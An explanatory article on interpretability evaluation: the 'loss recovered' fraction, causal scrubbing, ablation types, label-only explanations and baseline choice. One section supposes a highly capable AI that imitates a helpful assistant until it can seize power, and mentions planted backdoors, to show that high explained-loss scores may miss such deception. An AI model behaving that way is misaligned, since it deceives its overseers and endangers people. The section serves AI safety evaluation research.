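# Measuring how much of a model's loss an explanation accounts for: labels, confidence and the choice of baseline

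## What the explained fraction measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. An explanation might be that one component of a language model detects a repeated word and another copies whatever followed that word the first time. To measure how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, researchers often replace or scramble everything in the network that should not matter if the explanation is right, then measure how much worse the network performs. They express the result as a percentage on a scale from "nothing explained" to "as good as the untouched network". This percentage is the explained fraction, which many papers call "loss recovered". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists it under completeness, meaning how much of a model's behaviour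 the identified components account for.

### Networks and explanations as graphs

To test an explanation this way, a researcher first writes the network as a computational graph. Each node is a computation, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second uses the first's result. A node's activation is the value it produces on a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the nodes might be whole layers, single neurons, or attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The researcher can choose how to divide the network into nodes, as long as the graph computes exactly what the network computes.

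The explanation is a second, smaller graph. *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out its test for explanations, illustrates this with a toy network that reads three numbers and answers true or false. According to the explanation, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D computes whether at least one of these conditions holds. The third number and another node, C, play no part.

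A correspondence pairs each node of the small graph with its own node in the network, and wherever the small graph has an arrow, the network must have one between the paired nodes. The correspondence specifies which node is supposed to carry the fact "greater than 3", but not how the activation encodes it. Any part of the network without a partner in the small graph counts as unimportant.

Many researchers work with a simpler kind of explanation, a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe it as the subgraph mainly responsible for a network's output on some task. A circuit alone identifies which parts matter but not what each one computes.

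### Cross-entropy

Performance here usually means a loss, a number that is low when the network does well. For networks that choose among possible answers, the standard loss is cross-entropy. The loss on each input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, called the label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.61 nats.

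The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. If those three examples were the whole dataset, the loss would be 1.77 nats, and the one confident mistake would account for 87% of the total. A few confident mistakes can therefore affect the average more than hundreds of confident correct predictions.

### How ablation turns an explanation into a loss

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with another value to see whether the component matters. If it doesn't, the loss should hardly change. There are three common replacements. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on a different input.

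Redwood Research argues for resampling because it matches what people mean when they call a component unimportant. They usually mean that the component's activation carries no information about this particular input that the task requires, rather than that the network would work just as well with the component deleted. A value taken from another input has all the usual properties of that component's activations and loses only its connection with the right answer. Zeros and averages can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, with unpredictable effects on the loss. They also remove variation, and a network may tolerate a component fixed at its average but fail when that component carries information about the wrong input.

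Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study of small networks with most of their weights set to zero. They used mean ablation to test circuits for simple Python-completion tasks. They argue that pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt performance far more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. But they concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by Redwood's standard, and that in early experiments, replacing the unimportant parts with randomly drawn activations was a much harder test to pass.

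The choice of ablation can change which explanation scores better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of equally large circuits by editing circuits known from earlier work. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities are from those of the intact network, and then checked which circuit better reproduced the network's answers on unseen prompts. In a task where the network must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it to decide which circuit was better. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the type of ablation.

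### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from "this part does not matter" to claims about what the important parts compute. If node A carries only the fact that the first number exceeds 3, then its activation on any other input with that property should do equally well. The procedure makes every swap of this kind at once:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
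2. Start at the output and look at the nodes that feed into it. For each one with a partner in the explanation, draw a fresh input on which the partner has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the nodes without a partner, draw one input at random, with no restriction, and use their activations on it.
4. Move one level back and repeat, using each fresh input as the reference for its own branch, until every branch reaches the network's input. Then run the network forward on this mixture and record the loss.
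5. Do the same for many reference inputs and average the losses. The average is the explanation loss.

In the toy network, suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). Node D may take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because in both inputs at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. One level further back, nodes A and B have to match (8, 0, 4), so A may take its activation from any input whose first number is greater than 3, and B from any input whose second number is 3 or less. C may take its activation from any input. The network then runs on activations from several unrelated inputs, and it will perform as before only if the explanation identifies the information that the network uses.

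### The formula and its scale

An explanation loss of 0.8 nats means little by itself. It could be excellent for a hard task and dismal for an easy one. The explained fraction puts it between two reference points:

explained fraction = (baseline loss − explanation loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The model loss is the loss of the unaltered network, and the baseline loss is the loss the evaluator chooses to represent explaining nothing. For example, if the baseline loss is 2.0, the model loss is 0.4 and the explanation loss is 0.8, the explained fraction is (2.0 − 0.8) / (2.0 − 0.4) = 1.2 / 1.6, or 75%.

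The same ratio has several names. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls it "faithfulness", where 0 corresponds to mean-ablating the entire network and 1 to a perfect circuit. Barez and colleagues call it "loss recovery" for methods that replace a component's activations with a reconstruction, and their baseline is the loss after zero ablation, mean ablation or random noise. Some researchers don't use the ratio. Gao and colleagues, for example, looked for the smallest circuit that brought the task loss down to 0.15 nats, the loss of a network that gives every correct answer a probability of about 86%.

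A score of 0% means that the scrambled network does no better than the baseline, and 100% means that its average loss equals that of the original. Scores can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With an explanation loss of 2.4, the invented case scores −25%, because the swaps have made the network worse than the baseline chosen to represent no explanation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative scores without rounding them up to zero, because the sign is informative.

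With an explanation loss of 0.2, the score is 112.5%, and the scrambled network outperforms the real one. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls this overshoot and also leaves it unclipped. Overshoot is a warning sign, since an explanation of a network should not improve it. Redwood Research describes one possible cause, in which a network contains a useful rule of thumb and other components that suppress the rule where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those components only do harm, so an explanation that omits them makes the network look better than it is. This gain can also offset a loss elsewhere, so an explanation that omits one helpful part and one harmful part may score close to 100%.

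For reasons like these, the people who devised causal scrubbing cautioned that the percentage means little as a fraction. A score of 75% does not mean that three quarters of the mechanism is understood. They offered the percentage as a way to make losses easier to compare, and claimed only that explanations with scores closer to 100% make predictions that fit the network better. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the field, describes the same measure as the proportion of performance that the network maintains, which makes the caution easy to forget. Some months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote in the comments under Redwood Research's post that thinking they knew what "loss explained" means had been a substantial mistake.

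### Accuracy, faithfulness and detail

Part of the trouble is that a single number has to stand in for three separate properties.

The model loss shows how accurate the network is, and measuring it requires no explanation. A network that makes mistakes can still have a perfect explanation, and a good explanation should get the same inputs wrong as the network does. In Redwood's framework, the small graph may well represent an imperfect rule that sometimes disagrees with the label, and the network should be wrong on those inputs.

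Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the network does, including its mistakes. Geng and colleagues check it on most of their tasks by counting how often a circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, whether or not that answer is correct. The explained fraction does not measure faithfulness, because it compares two losses that both depend on the labels. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 on some input. A faithful explanation should reproduce that error. An explanation that changed the 0.01 to 0.99 would misdescribe the network, but its loss on that input would fall by about 4.6 nats and its explained fraction would rise.

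An explanation is more detailed when it makes more claims about the network. Erik Jenner and co-authors (2023), in a comparison of causal scrubbing with related methods, point out that a small graph that copies the whole network, with every node storing everything that reaches it, always passes causal scrubbing. If all the information in every node matters, no swaps are allowed, and the loss cannot change. Each substantive claim added to an explanation allows more swaps, so the loss can change. When Redwood Research tested a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and the explanation that combined all their claims scored 72%. The combined explanation is the most informative of the three, but ranking them by score alone would put it last.

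### What the evaluator has to decide

Before the formula yields a number, someone has to settle four things that it leaves open.

The explained fraction depends on where the graph ends. The graph can stop at the network's output, or it can continue through the comparison with the label to the loss, as in Redwood's usual set-up. If it continues to the loss, the label is an input to the computation being explained, and an explanation can score well by referring to the label. The fraction also depends on the baseline loss. In the invented case above, raising the baseline from 2.0 to 4.0 increases the same explanation's score from 75% to 89%.

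The evaluator must also choose whether to compare losses, full output probabilities or final answers. A similar loss shows only that the explanation performs about as well as the network, while comparing probabilities or answers can show whether it reproduces the network's behaviour.

Causal scrubbing averages the losses over all inputs and then compares the two averages. Jenner and co-authors note that this is more lenient than comparing input by input, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that computing a separate ratio for every input can produce alarming values where the denominator is very small, even when the circuit has no serious defect. It favours dividing one sum by another instead.

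## Deciding whether the graph ends at the output or at the loss

A network's output depends only on its input, while its loss also depends on the label, which the network never receives. Ending the graph at the loss therefore lets an explanation refer to the correct answer.

### How the label enters the graph

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of the average value of some function over a dataset. To explain why a network gets a low loss, Redwood Research attaches the label to each data point and places the loss function after the network. In the toy example with three numbers, a data point is (5, 6, 7, True). The network computes its answer from the numbers, and a final step compares that answer with "True". In the parentheses study, the dataset needs no label column because a node computes from the sequence whether the parentheses balance. This computation is always correct, and the loss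 calculation uses its result.

The method treats the network and its scoring as parts of one graph, with no marked boundary between them, and applies the same swapping rules to both. Training software similarly builds one graph from the input to the loss and computes gradients back through all of it. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, another write-up of the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that a researcher can choose the loss function and the dataset to isolate one behaviour, or can try to explain the low loss on all the training data.

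Jenner and co-authors describe this last step as discarding information. A researcher who wants to explain only one aspect of the output adds a final node that "forgets" everything else, and the loss is their example. Cross-entropy keeps the probability that the network gave to the correct answer but discards which answer that was. A confident, correct answer has a loss of 0.01 nats whether it is "true" or "false". With more than two classes, cross-entropy also discards how the network divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

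Averaging the loss over inputs removes still more information about the output. Suppose a network outputs sin x, the correct answer is 0 for every input in the data, and the loss is the squared error. Over a full cycle, the average loss is 0.5. An explanation that changes the output to cos x also gives an average loss of 0.5, so it scores 100%, although the two curves differ almost everywhere.

Ending the graph at the output solves this only if the evaluator also compares the outputs input by input. Causal scrubbing compares averages, and shuffling a network's outputs among its inputs doesn't change the average output, so even the explanation that nothing in the network matters would pass.

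### Good reasons to explain a loss

Explaining a loss is often the right aim. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 methods that measure the importance of a model's input features by removing them, and sorted the methods partly by what each one explains. SHAP, one of the most widely used, explains individual predictions, and its variant LossSHAP explains the loss on those predictions. SAGE and Shapley Effects both explain the loss over a whole dataset, but SAGE measures it against the labels and Shapley Effects against the model's own output.

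SHAP reveals input features to a model one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change, averaged over all possible orders. When SHAP measures the change in the prediction, it shows why a model predicts that an operation will take four hours. Measuring the change in the loss instead shows which features made that prediction better or worse, which is more useful for finding faults.

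In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues attributed a model's loss to its input features, using hospital records of 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, then simulated its use over the next three years. Two thirds of the way through the data, they introduced an error by swapping the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The error was not apparent in the model's overall loss, but the share of the loss attributed to the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began. The same method also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced. One was a temporary fault in the configuration of the medical records, which appeared as a spike in the error attributed to general anaesthesia. The other was that information about atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, improved the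 model's predictions at first but later made them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a short software guide, notes that the user must supply labels to explain a model's loss, and that the starting point of the attribution then depends on the label. SHAP's explanation of a prediction starts from the model's average output, but its explanation of a loss needs a separate starting value for each possible label. Two people with identical features and different labels would get the same explanation of the prediction but different explanations of the loss.

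The hospital study uses the label only for measurement and gives credit only to features that the model received, such as the room number. Causal scrubbing doesn't have this restriction, because an explanation may state that some node carries the correct answer.

There is also a case for explaining a network's loss rather than its outputs. The outputs contain noise, which a complete explanation would have to reproduce. Even an untrained network, which does nothing of interest, has a complicated pattern of outputs. Someone who wants to know why a network does well on test data, in the hope of predicting how it will do on other data, may reasonably ignore anything that doesn't affect the average loss. However, effects that cancel out on one dataset can matter on another. For example, some memorised training data might do no harm on the test set but ruin performance elsewhere. The loss is therefore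 a suitable endpoint for explaining why a network does well on a particular dataset, but a poor one for explaining what the network does.

### Why the label-only explanation always scores 100%

The simplest explanation that uses the label is that the network's output encodes the correct answer. It leaves out how the network finds that answer. Under causal scrubbing, this label-only explanation permits one kind of swap, replacing the output on any input with the output on any other input that has the same label.

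Write p(x) for the network's output on input x, and L(p, y) for the loss when the output is p and the label is y. The proof that these swaps cannot change the average loss takes four steps:

1. Draw a reference example (x, y) from the dataset.
2. Draw a second input x′ at random from all the inputs with label y, and use p(x′) in place of p(x). The loss is now L(p(x′), y).
3. Among the inputs with label y, every input is as likely to be x′ as it was to be x. For each label, p(x′) therefore has the same distribution as p(x). The labels come from the reference examples, so their frequencies are also the same as before. It follows that the pair (p(x′), y) has the same joint distribution as the pair (p(x), y).
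4. The expected loss is the average of L over that joint distribution, so it has not changed.

The explanation loss equals the model loss, and the explained fraction becomes

(baseline loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − model loss) = 100%.

The choice of baseline makes no difference, as long as its loss differs from the model's. The proof also assumes nothing about the network's design, its accuracy or the type of loss, so a network that is wrong nine times out of ten also gets 100%. An experiment with a limited number of swaps will give a result slightly above or below 100%, only because of sampling error.

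The parentheses study includes this test as Experiment 0a. The explanation is that the network's output encodes whether the sequence balances, so one sequence's output may be replaced with another's if both are balanced or both are unbalanced. The loss stays at 0.0003, the same as for the untouched network. The researchers presented the experiment as a trivial reference point and used it to set the top of their scale, so an explanation with no claims about the network's interior scores 100%, higher than all the more detailed explanations they tested.

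### What the swaps do to individual answers

An invented network shows what this unchanged average can hide. The network chooses between two equally common classes. In each class, it gives a probability of 0.99 to the right answer on 90% of the inputs and 0.99 to the wrong answer on the other 10%. Its loss is

0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.470 nats.

After the swaps, each input is paired with the output of some input with the same label. Of those outputs, 90% are right and 10% are wrong, so the loss is again 0.470 nats.

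However, the answers to individual inputs have changed a good deal. An input the network got right keeps its answer with probability 0.9, and one it got wrong keeps its answer with probability 0.1, so the swapped answer matches the original on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. Half of the mismatches raise the loss by about 4.6 nats and half lower it by the same amount. The average absolute change per input is 0.83 nats, more than the whole loss that the explanation was supposed to account for.

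A comparison of outputs would expose the label-only explanation in this case, but the evidence disappears as the network improves. The table gives the same calculation for more accurate networks, with the same probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the errors again spread evenly over the classes.

| Accuracy | Loss before and after swapping (nats) | Answers that match | Match on the network's errors | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
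|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.470 | 82% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 98.02% | 1% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.015 | 99.80% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.011 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 1 |

The mismatch on errors gets worse down the table, but the errors become rarer. The parentheses network is right 99.99% of the time, so a test on 2,000 sequences, the number the study used for each experiment, would contain 0.2 errors on average. Almost all outputs for the same label are then nearly identical, and the label-only explanation reproduces the network's behaviour about as well as it reproduces the loss. The explanation has become true because the classifier is good, but it is uninformative about how the classifier works.

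Causal scrubbing lets a researcher replace the original function with any other that gives the same value on every data point. If the graph ends at the loss and the network is perfect on the dataset, the loss is zero on every data point, so a function that always returns zero can replace the whole computation, including the network. Jenner and co-authors point out that when the final output is constant, an explanation can contain any circuits and still pass.

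Explanations that leave out the label can also be true but uninformative. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial graphs whose workings are known. One graph takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether the reciprocal of the first is smaller than the reciprocal of the second. One explanation is that the graph checks whether the first digit is larger. The two conditions always agree, so the explanation passes with a loss of zero, although the graph never compares the digits directly. The post argues that a method for evaluating explanations should measure how specific they are as well as whether they pass.

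### When the label makes an explanation beat the network

The label-only explanation does not change the average loss. Other explanations that use the label can achieve a lower loss than the network, even when they are plainly false. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing does not always reject a false explanation, and a guessing game shows how badly it can fail.

In this game the network receives a number and a setting, which is EASY half the time and HARD the other half. It has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that looks random to anyone who cannot compute it. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Right answers gain points and wrong answers lose them, and the stakes are higher on HARD.

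A network that cannot compute hashes should guess on EASY, where a coin flip gains half a point on average, and answer "I don't know" on HARD, where a coin flip would lose five points. Suppose the network does this, and someone explains it by saying that it guesses on EASY and gives the correct answer on HARD. The explanation is wrong about HARD, because the network cannot compute the correct answer there.

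To test the explanation, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the explanation predicts the same answer. For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, the explanation predicts that the network answers 1, so the replacement may be another HARD input whose correct answer is 1 or an EASY input on which the network guesses 1. If zeros and ones are equally common among the guesses and the correct answers, each kind turns up half the time. On the HARD replacement, the network outputs "I don't know" and scores zero. On the EASY replacement, it outputs 1, which is correct for the original input and scores ten points.

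| Setting | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Network's average | Average after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | | | | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The false explanation does slightly worse than the network on EASY, where half of the guesses turn into "I don't know", and far better on HARD. Overall, it earns more than ten times as many points as the network. The explained fraction can be calculated from points in the same way as from losses. If 0% is set at the average score when outputs are shuffled at random among all inputs, which is −1.125 points, the explanation scores 273%.

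Mixing guesses with labels causes the problem. The explanation uses the label of the HARD input to select, from a pool of blind guesses, the ones that happen to be right for that input. The tendency to guess comes from the network, but the explanation adds the information about when to guess.

A score of 273% is suspicious, but a smaller gain of this kind can go unnoticed when it offsets a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add distinctions that the swaps must respect, and checking whether the result changes much. In the guessing game, if EASY inputs may replace only EASY inputs and HARD only HARD, the average falls from 2.625 back to 0.25. Adding this one distinction is enough to show that the explanation had left out something important.

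The same remedy fails against the label-only explanation. Suppose an adversary requires swapped inputs to share both their label and a second property, such as length. The earlier proof then applies within each combination of label and length, so the loss is still the same. No further restriction on the swaps will change the score, because the explanation contains no false claim about the average loss.

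### The assistant that only seems helpful

People have made a similar argument about using explained loss to show that an AI system is safe. Suppose a system far more capable than people poses as a helpful assistant, and acts as the assistant would except when it could seize power. On a dataset without such situations, the explanation "this system behaves like the assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss, but using the system would still be a disaster. The danger would go away only if people ran the explanation instead of the system. Otherwise, the score offers a guarantee only if the explanation holds on every input that matters, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

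Researchers want to understand a deceptive system's internals, and do not expect the percentage of loss explained to detect the deception directly. A good account of those internals would include the component that checks whether seizing power is possible. On tasks that people do not know how to program, explaining most of the loss in terms a person can understand would already require a great deal of insight. A deceptive system would also presumably reason about its situation on a fair share of ordinary inputs. If so, an explanation that covered 99.9% of the loss and had been checked against the internals with causal scrubbing would probably reveal the deception.

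This reply is persuasive for explanations that describe the internals, but not for "behaves like the assistant", which, like the label-only explanation, names the behaviour without describing the mechanism. Defenders of the measure also concede that the missing 0.1% could be the part that matters, or that someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary training would not produce. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argues more generally that mechanisms agreeing on the test data may behave very differently on other inputs, so an explanation is only as reassuring as the worst mechanism that fits it.

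### Giving credit only for what goes beyond the label

Researchers ran into the same difficulty when evaluating written rationales, the sentences in which a language model justifies its answer. They often test whether a rationale helps an observer predict the answer, but a rationale that simply restates the answer passes this test easily.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They measured how much more often a second language model, the observer, predicted the first model's answer from the question and rationale than from the question alone. They split the examples by whether the observer could predict the answer from the rationale alone, which they took as a sign that the rationale gave the answer away. The score is the unweighted average of the gains in the two groups. They did not treat giving the answer away as a fault in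 itself, since by their estimate human rationales do so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

Those high rates make the correction sensitive to a small share of the examples. At 97%, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, so each of them counts about 32 times as much as an example from the larger group. *RORA* (2024), a later method for scoring rationales, warns that leaked answers may be too common for this kind of averaging to work.

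Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, took a more direct approach. For each question they built an empty rationale that merely combines the question with the answer. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model tries to recover the answer from the empty rationale alone, and another also sees the real rationale. The score is the difference between the log probabilities that they give to the answer:

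REV = log (probability with both rationales) − log (probability with the empty rationale).

By definition, Chen and colleagues' measure gives a score of about zero to a rationale that adds nothing. When they tested empty rationales on a set of commonsense questions, these scored low on their measure but quite high on the leakage-adjusted measure and on another based on accuracy.

The same idea gives a control for explanations of networks. The evaluator first scores the label-only explanation using the same data, loss and code. The result should be 100%, within sampling error. If it isn't, the code probably has a fault, or the loss depends on something besides the output and the label. The second problem occurs in the guessing game, where the points also depend on the setting, so the "label" has to include both the correct bit and whether the input was EASY or HARD.

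Once the control has scored 100%, the same score no longer shows that an explanation is good. Subtracting the control's score, as in *REV*, would leave every accurate explanation with zero or less. Instead, the evaluator adds claims about which components compute which intermediate facts, runs causal scrubbing with the extra swaps these claims permit, and measures how much of the 100% remains. In the parentheses study, the combined explanation retained 72%. This is more impressive than the 100% from Experiment 0a, because the test included swaps deep inside the network that the test of the label-only explanation did not.

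An experiment in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows how much these extra claims can add. The experiment's graph adds four digits in a fixed order, starting with the first two. The researchers tested 24 explanations, one for each order in which the digits could be added. All 24 give the same, correct total, so a test of the final answer alone could not distinguish them. Causal scrubbing could, because each explanation also specified the intermediate sums. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, since their sum is the same either way. Other changes to the order did raise it, and explanations with more wrong steps generally did worse.

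Labels can also enter an explanation through its intermediate claims. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and has little power to separate features that usually do. Suppose a component is claimed to detect whether a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and this feature nearly always agrees with the label in the data. The swaps for that component will then mostly preserve the label, whatever the component computes. A simple check is to rerun the test with "carries the label" in place of the claimed feature. If the score is just as high, the data give no reason to prefer the more detailed claim. The evaluator then needs inputs on which the feature and the label disagree, such as a sequence that has equal numbers of each parenthesis but begins with a closing one.

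## Choosing the baseline loss

The label-only explanation scores 100% against any baseline, but the score of any other explanation depends on which loss the evaluator counts as 0%. That loss is supposed to represent explaining nothing, but someone who can't explain a classifier may still know which answers are possible, how often each is correct, or which answers the network tends to give.

### What each baseline represents

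The uniform loss is the loss from giving every class the same probability. With K classes, the correct answer always gets a probability of 1/K, so the loss is ln K, which is 0.69 nats for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. Someone who knew the possible answers and nothing else would have this loss. A classifier should also have it before training if its final layer is properly initialised. Molas (2023), in *bias initialization*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's advice to check this.

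The class-frequency loss is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach if it knows how often each class occurs but cannot see the input. If class y makes up a share π_y of the data, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its share. The average loss is then −Σ π_y ln π_y, the entropy of the labels. Networks tend to learn these frequencies very early. According to cmpatino's *Initializing the Bias in Output Layers*, Karpathy recommends building them into the network's initialization when the classes are imbalanced, because otherwise the network spends its first few training steps learning little else.

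The shuffled-label loss is computed by pairing each of the network's outputs with a label drawn at random from the data. It represents someone who has a complete list of the outputs but doesn't know which input produced which. This is an odd kind of ignorance to represent this way, because a person in that position would hedge, whereas the shuffled outputs are as confident as before and many are now wrong.

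### Why shuffled labels cost more than a constant guess

The shuffled-label loss is never lower than the class-frequency loss. We write p_y(x) for the probability the network gives class y on input x.

1. After shuffling, the label paired with x is y with probability π_y, whatever x is. The expected loss on x is therefore Σ π_y × (−ln p_y(x)).
2. Split the logarithm into two parts: −ln p_y(x) = −ln π_y + ln(π_y / p_y(x)).
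3. Averaged over the labels, the first part is −Σ π_y ln π_y, the label entropy. The second is Σ π_y ln(π_y / p_y(x)), the KL divergence from the class frequencies to the network's output on x.
4. Average over all inputs. The entropy is the same for each of them, so

shuffled-label loss = label entropy + average KL divergence from the class frequencies to the network's output.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The two baselines are therefore equal only for a network that outputs the class frequencies on every input. The expression in step 1 is also the best way to compute the baseline, because averaging over all possible labels avoids the noise of a single random shuffle.

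The extra term can be understood in terms of data compression. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, Roulston and Smith (2002) judge a forecast by how much it would help compress a record of what happened, and they arrive at a logarithmic score, like cross-entropy. The label entropy is the average code length per label when the code is built for the labels' frequencies. The KL divergence is the average extra length per label when the code is built for the wrong input.

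That extra loss grows with the network's confidence. With two equally common classes and a network that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9, the shuffled-label loss is 1.20 nats. At 0.99 it is 2.31, and at 0.999 it is 3.45. Each additional nine adds about 1.15 nats, while the class-frequency loss stays at 0.69.

Confidence can greatly increase a network's loss even when the network has learned nothing. skeptric's *Makemore Subreddits*, part of a blog series on small language models, describes a network that had a loss of 29.9 nats before training. Assigning equal probability to its 38 possible tokens would have given a loss of 3.6 nats, so at least 26 of the 29.9 nats came from unfounded confidence. The untrained network's outputs had no systematic connection with the correct answers, so shuffling the labels would hardly have changed its loss.

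### Converting a score from one baseline to another

The unexplained fraction, which is 100% minus the score, makes conversion simple:

unexplained fraction = (explanation loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline appears only in the denominator. To change baselines, multiply by the ratio of the two denominators:

new unexplained fraction = old unexplained fraction × (old baseline − model loss) / (new baseline − model loss)

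An invented network has a model loss of 0.2 nats, a shuffled-label loss of 4.2 and a uniform loss of 0.7. The denominators are 4.0 and 0.5, so their ratio is 8. An explanation that scores 90% against shuffled labels leaves 10% unexplained. Against the uniform loss, it leaves 8 × 10% = 80% unexplained and scores 20%. Calculating the score directly gives the same result, since the explanation loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.6 nats and (0.7 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 20%.

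| Against shuffled labels | Explanation loss (nats) | Against the uniform loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 20% |
| 87.5% | 0.7 | 0% |
| 75% | 1.2 | −100% |

For this network, any score below 87.5% against shuffled labels means that the explanation loss is worse than that of an equal guess.

Changing the baseline never changes the order of two explanations of the same network on the same data, as long as both baselines are above the model loss. But it can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose a less confident network has the same model loss (0.2) and uniform loss (0.7) as the first, but a shuffled-label loss of only 1.2. An explanation of it with a loss of 0.4 scores 80% against shuffled labels and 60% against the uniform loss. The first network's explanation, with a loss of 0.6, scored 90% and 20%, so it ranks higher against shuffled labels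 and lower against the uniform loss.

Converting someone else's score requires the model loss and both baselines. A paper that gives only a percentage doesn't provide enough information.

### What a score against shuffled labels measures

Suppose the network is always right, each correct answer costs a small loss s, and each wrong answer would cost a large loss w. After the swaps, a share a of the answers is still correct. If the outputs were shuffled among all the inputs, the share correct would be a₀. The three losses are:

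- model loss = s
- explanation loss = a × s + (1 − a) × w
- shuffled-label loss = a₀ × s + (1 − a₀) × w

Both the numerator and the denominator of the explained fraction then contain the factor (w − s), which cancels:

explained fraction = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The score is the explanation's accuracy, rescaled so that chance accuracy, a₀, becomes 0% and perfect accuracy becomes 100%. For a network that is always right, a₀ is the probability that two randomly drawn examples have the same label, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. Weather forecasters call this score the Heidke skill score. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, the US agency uses it for its seasonal outlooks.

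The formula no longer contains the network's confidence, which still has a large effect when the baseline is the uniform loss. In the next table, the two classes are equally common, the network is always right, and the explanation is 80% accurate. Only the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer varies.

| Probability given to the chosen answer | Explanation loss (nats) | Shuffled-label loss (nats) | Against shuffled labels | Against the uniform loss |
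|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 2.31 | 60% | −35% |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 3.45 | 60% | −100% |
| 0.9999 | 1.84 | 4.61 | 60% | −166% |

At a confidence of 0.999, an explanation has to be right about 90% of the time to do better than assigning each outcome a probability of 0.5, but only more than 50% of the time to get a positive score against shuffled labels.

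Redwood Research uses the shuffled-label loss because it wants to explain why the network makes the particular guesses it makes, although it acknowledges that this baseline is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess made with no information. The emptiest possible explanation is that the network's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. Under this explanation, causal scrubbing would swap every output for a random one, and the result would be exactly the shuffled-label loss. The explanation would therefore score 0%, which makes sense because it explains nothing. With the uniform loss as the baseline, the same explanation of the 0.999 network would score about −400%.

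The negative scores in the table also make the explanation look worse than it is. Its answers are right 80% of the time, so they carry information about the labels. Most of the loss comes from giving those answers a confidence of 0.999. Changing each 0.999 to 0.8 would reduce the loss from 1.38 to 0.50 nats, below the 0.69 that results from giving both labels equal probability.

So there is a good case for the shuffled baseline when the swaps leave the network as confident as before. The trouble starts when they don't. Suppose an ablation destroys all the information in the 0.999 network, and it now gives 0.5 to both classes on every input. Its loss is 0.69 nats, and its score against shuffled labels is

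(3.45 − 0.69) / (3.45 − 0.001) = 80%.

The explanation with 80% accuracy scored only 60%. A network that no longer distinguishes between inputs scores higher, simply because it has become less confident. Mean ablation can easily make a network less confident, since it removes variation. Resampling is less likely to, but swaps deep inside a network can also leave it with conflicting evidence and less confident outputs. Anyone who uses the shuffled baseline should check whether the ablated network is still as confident as the original.

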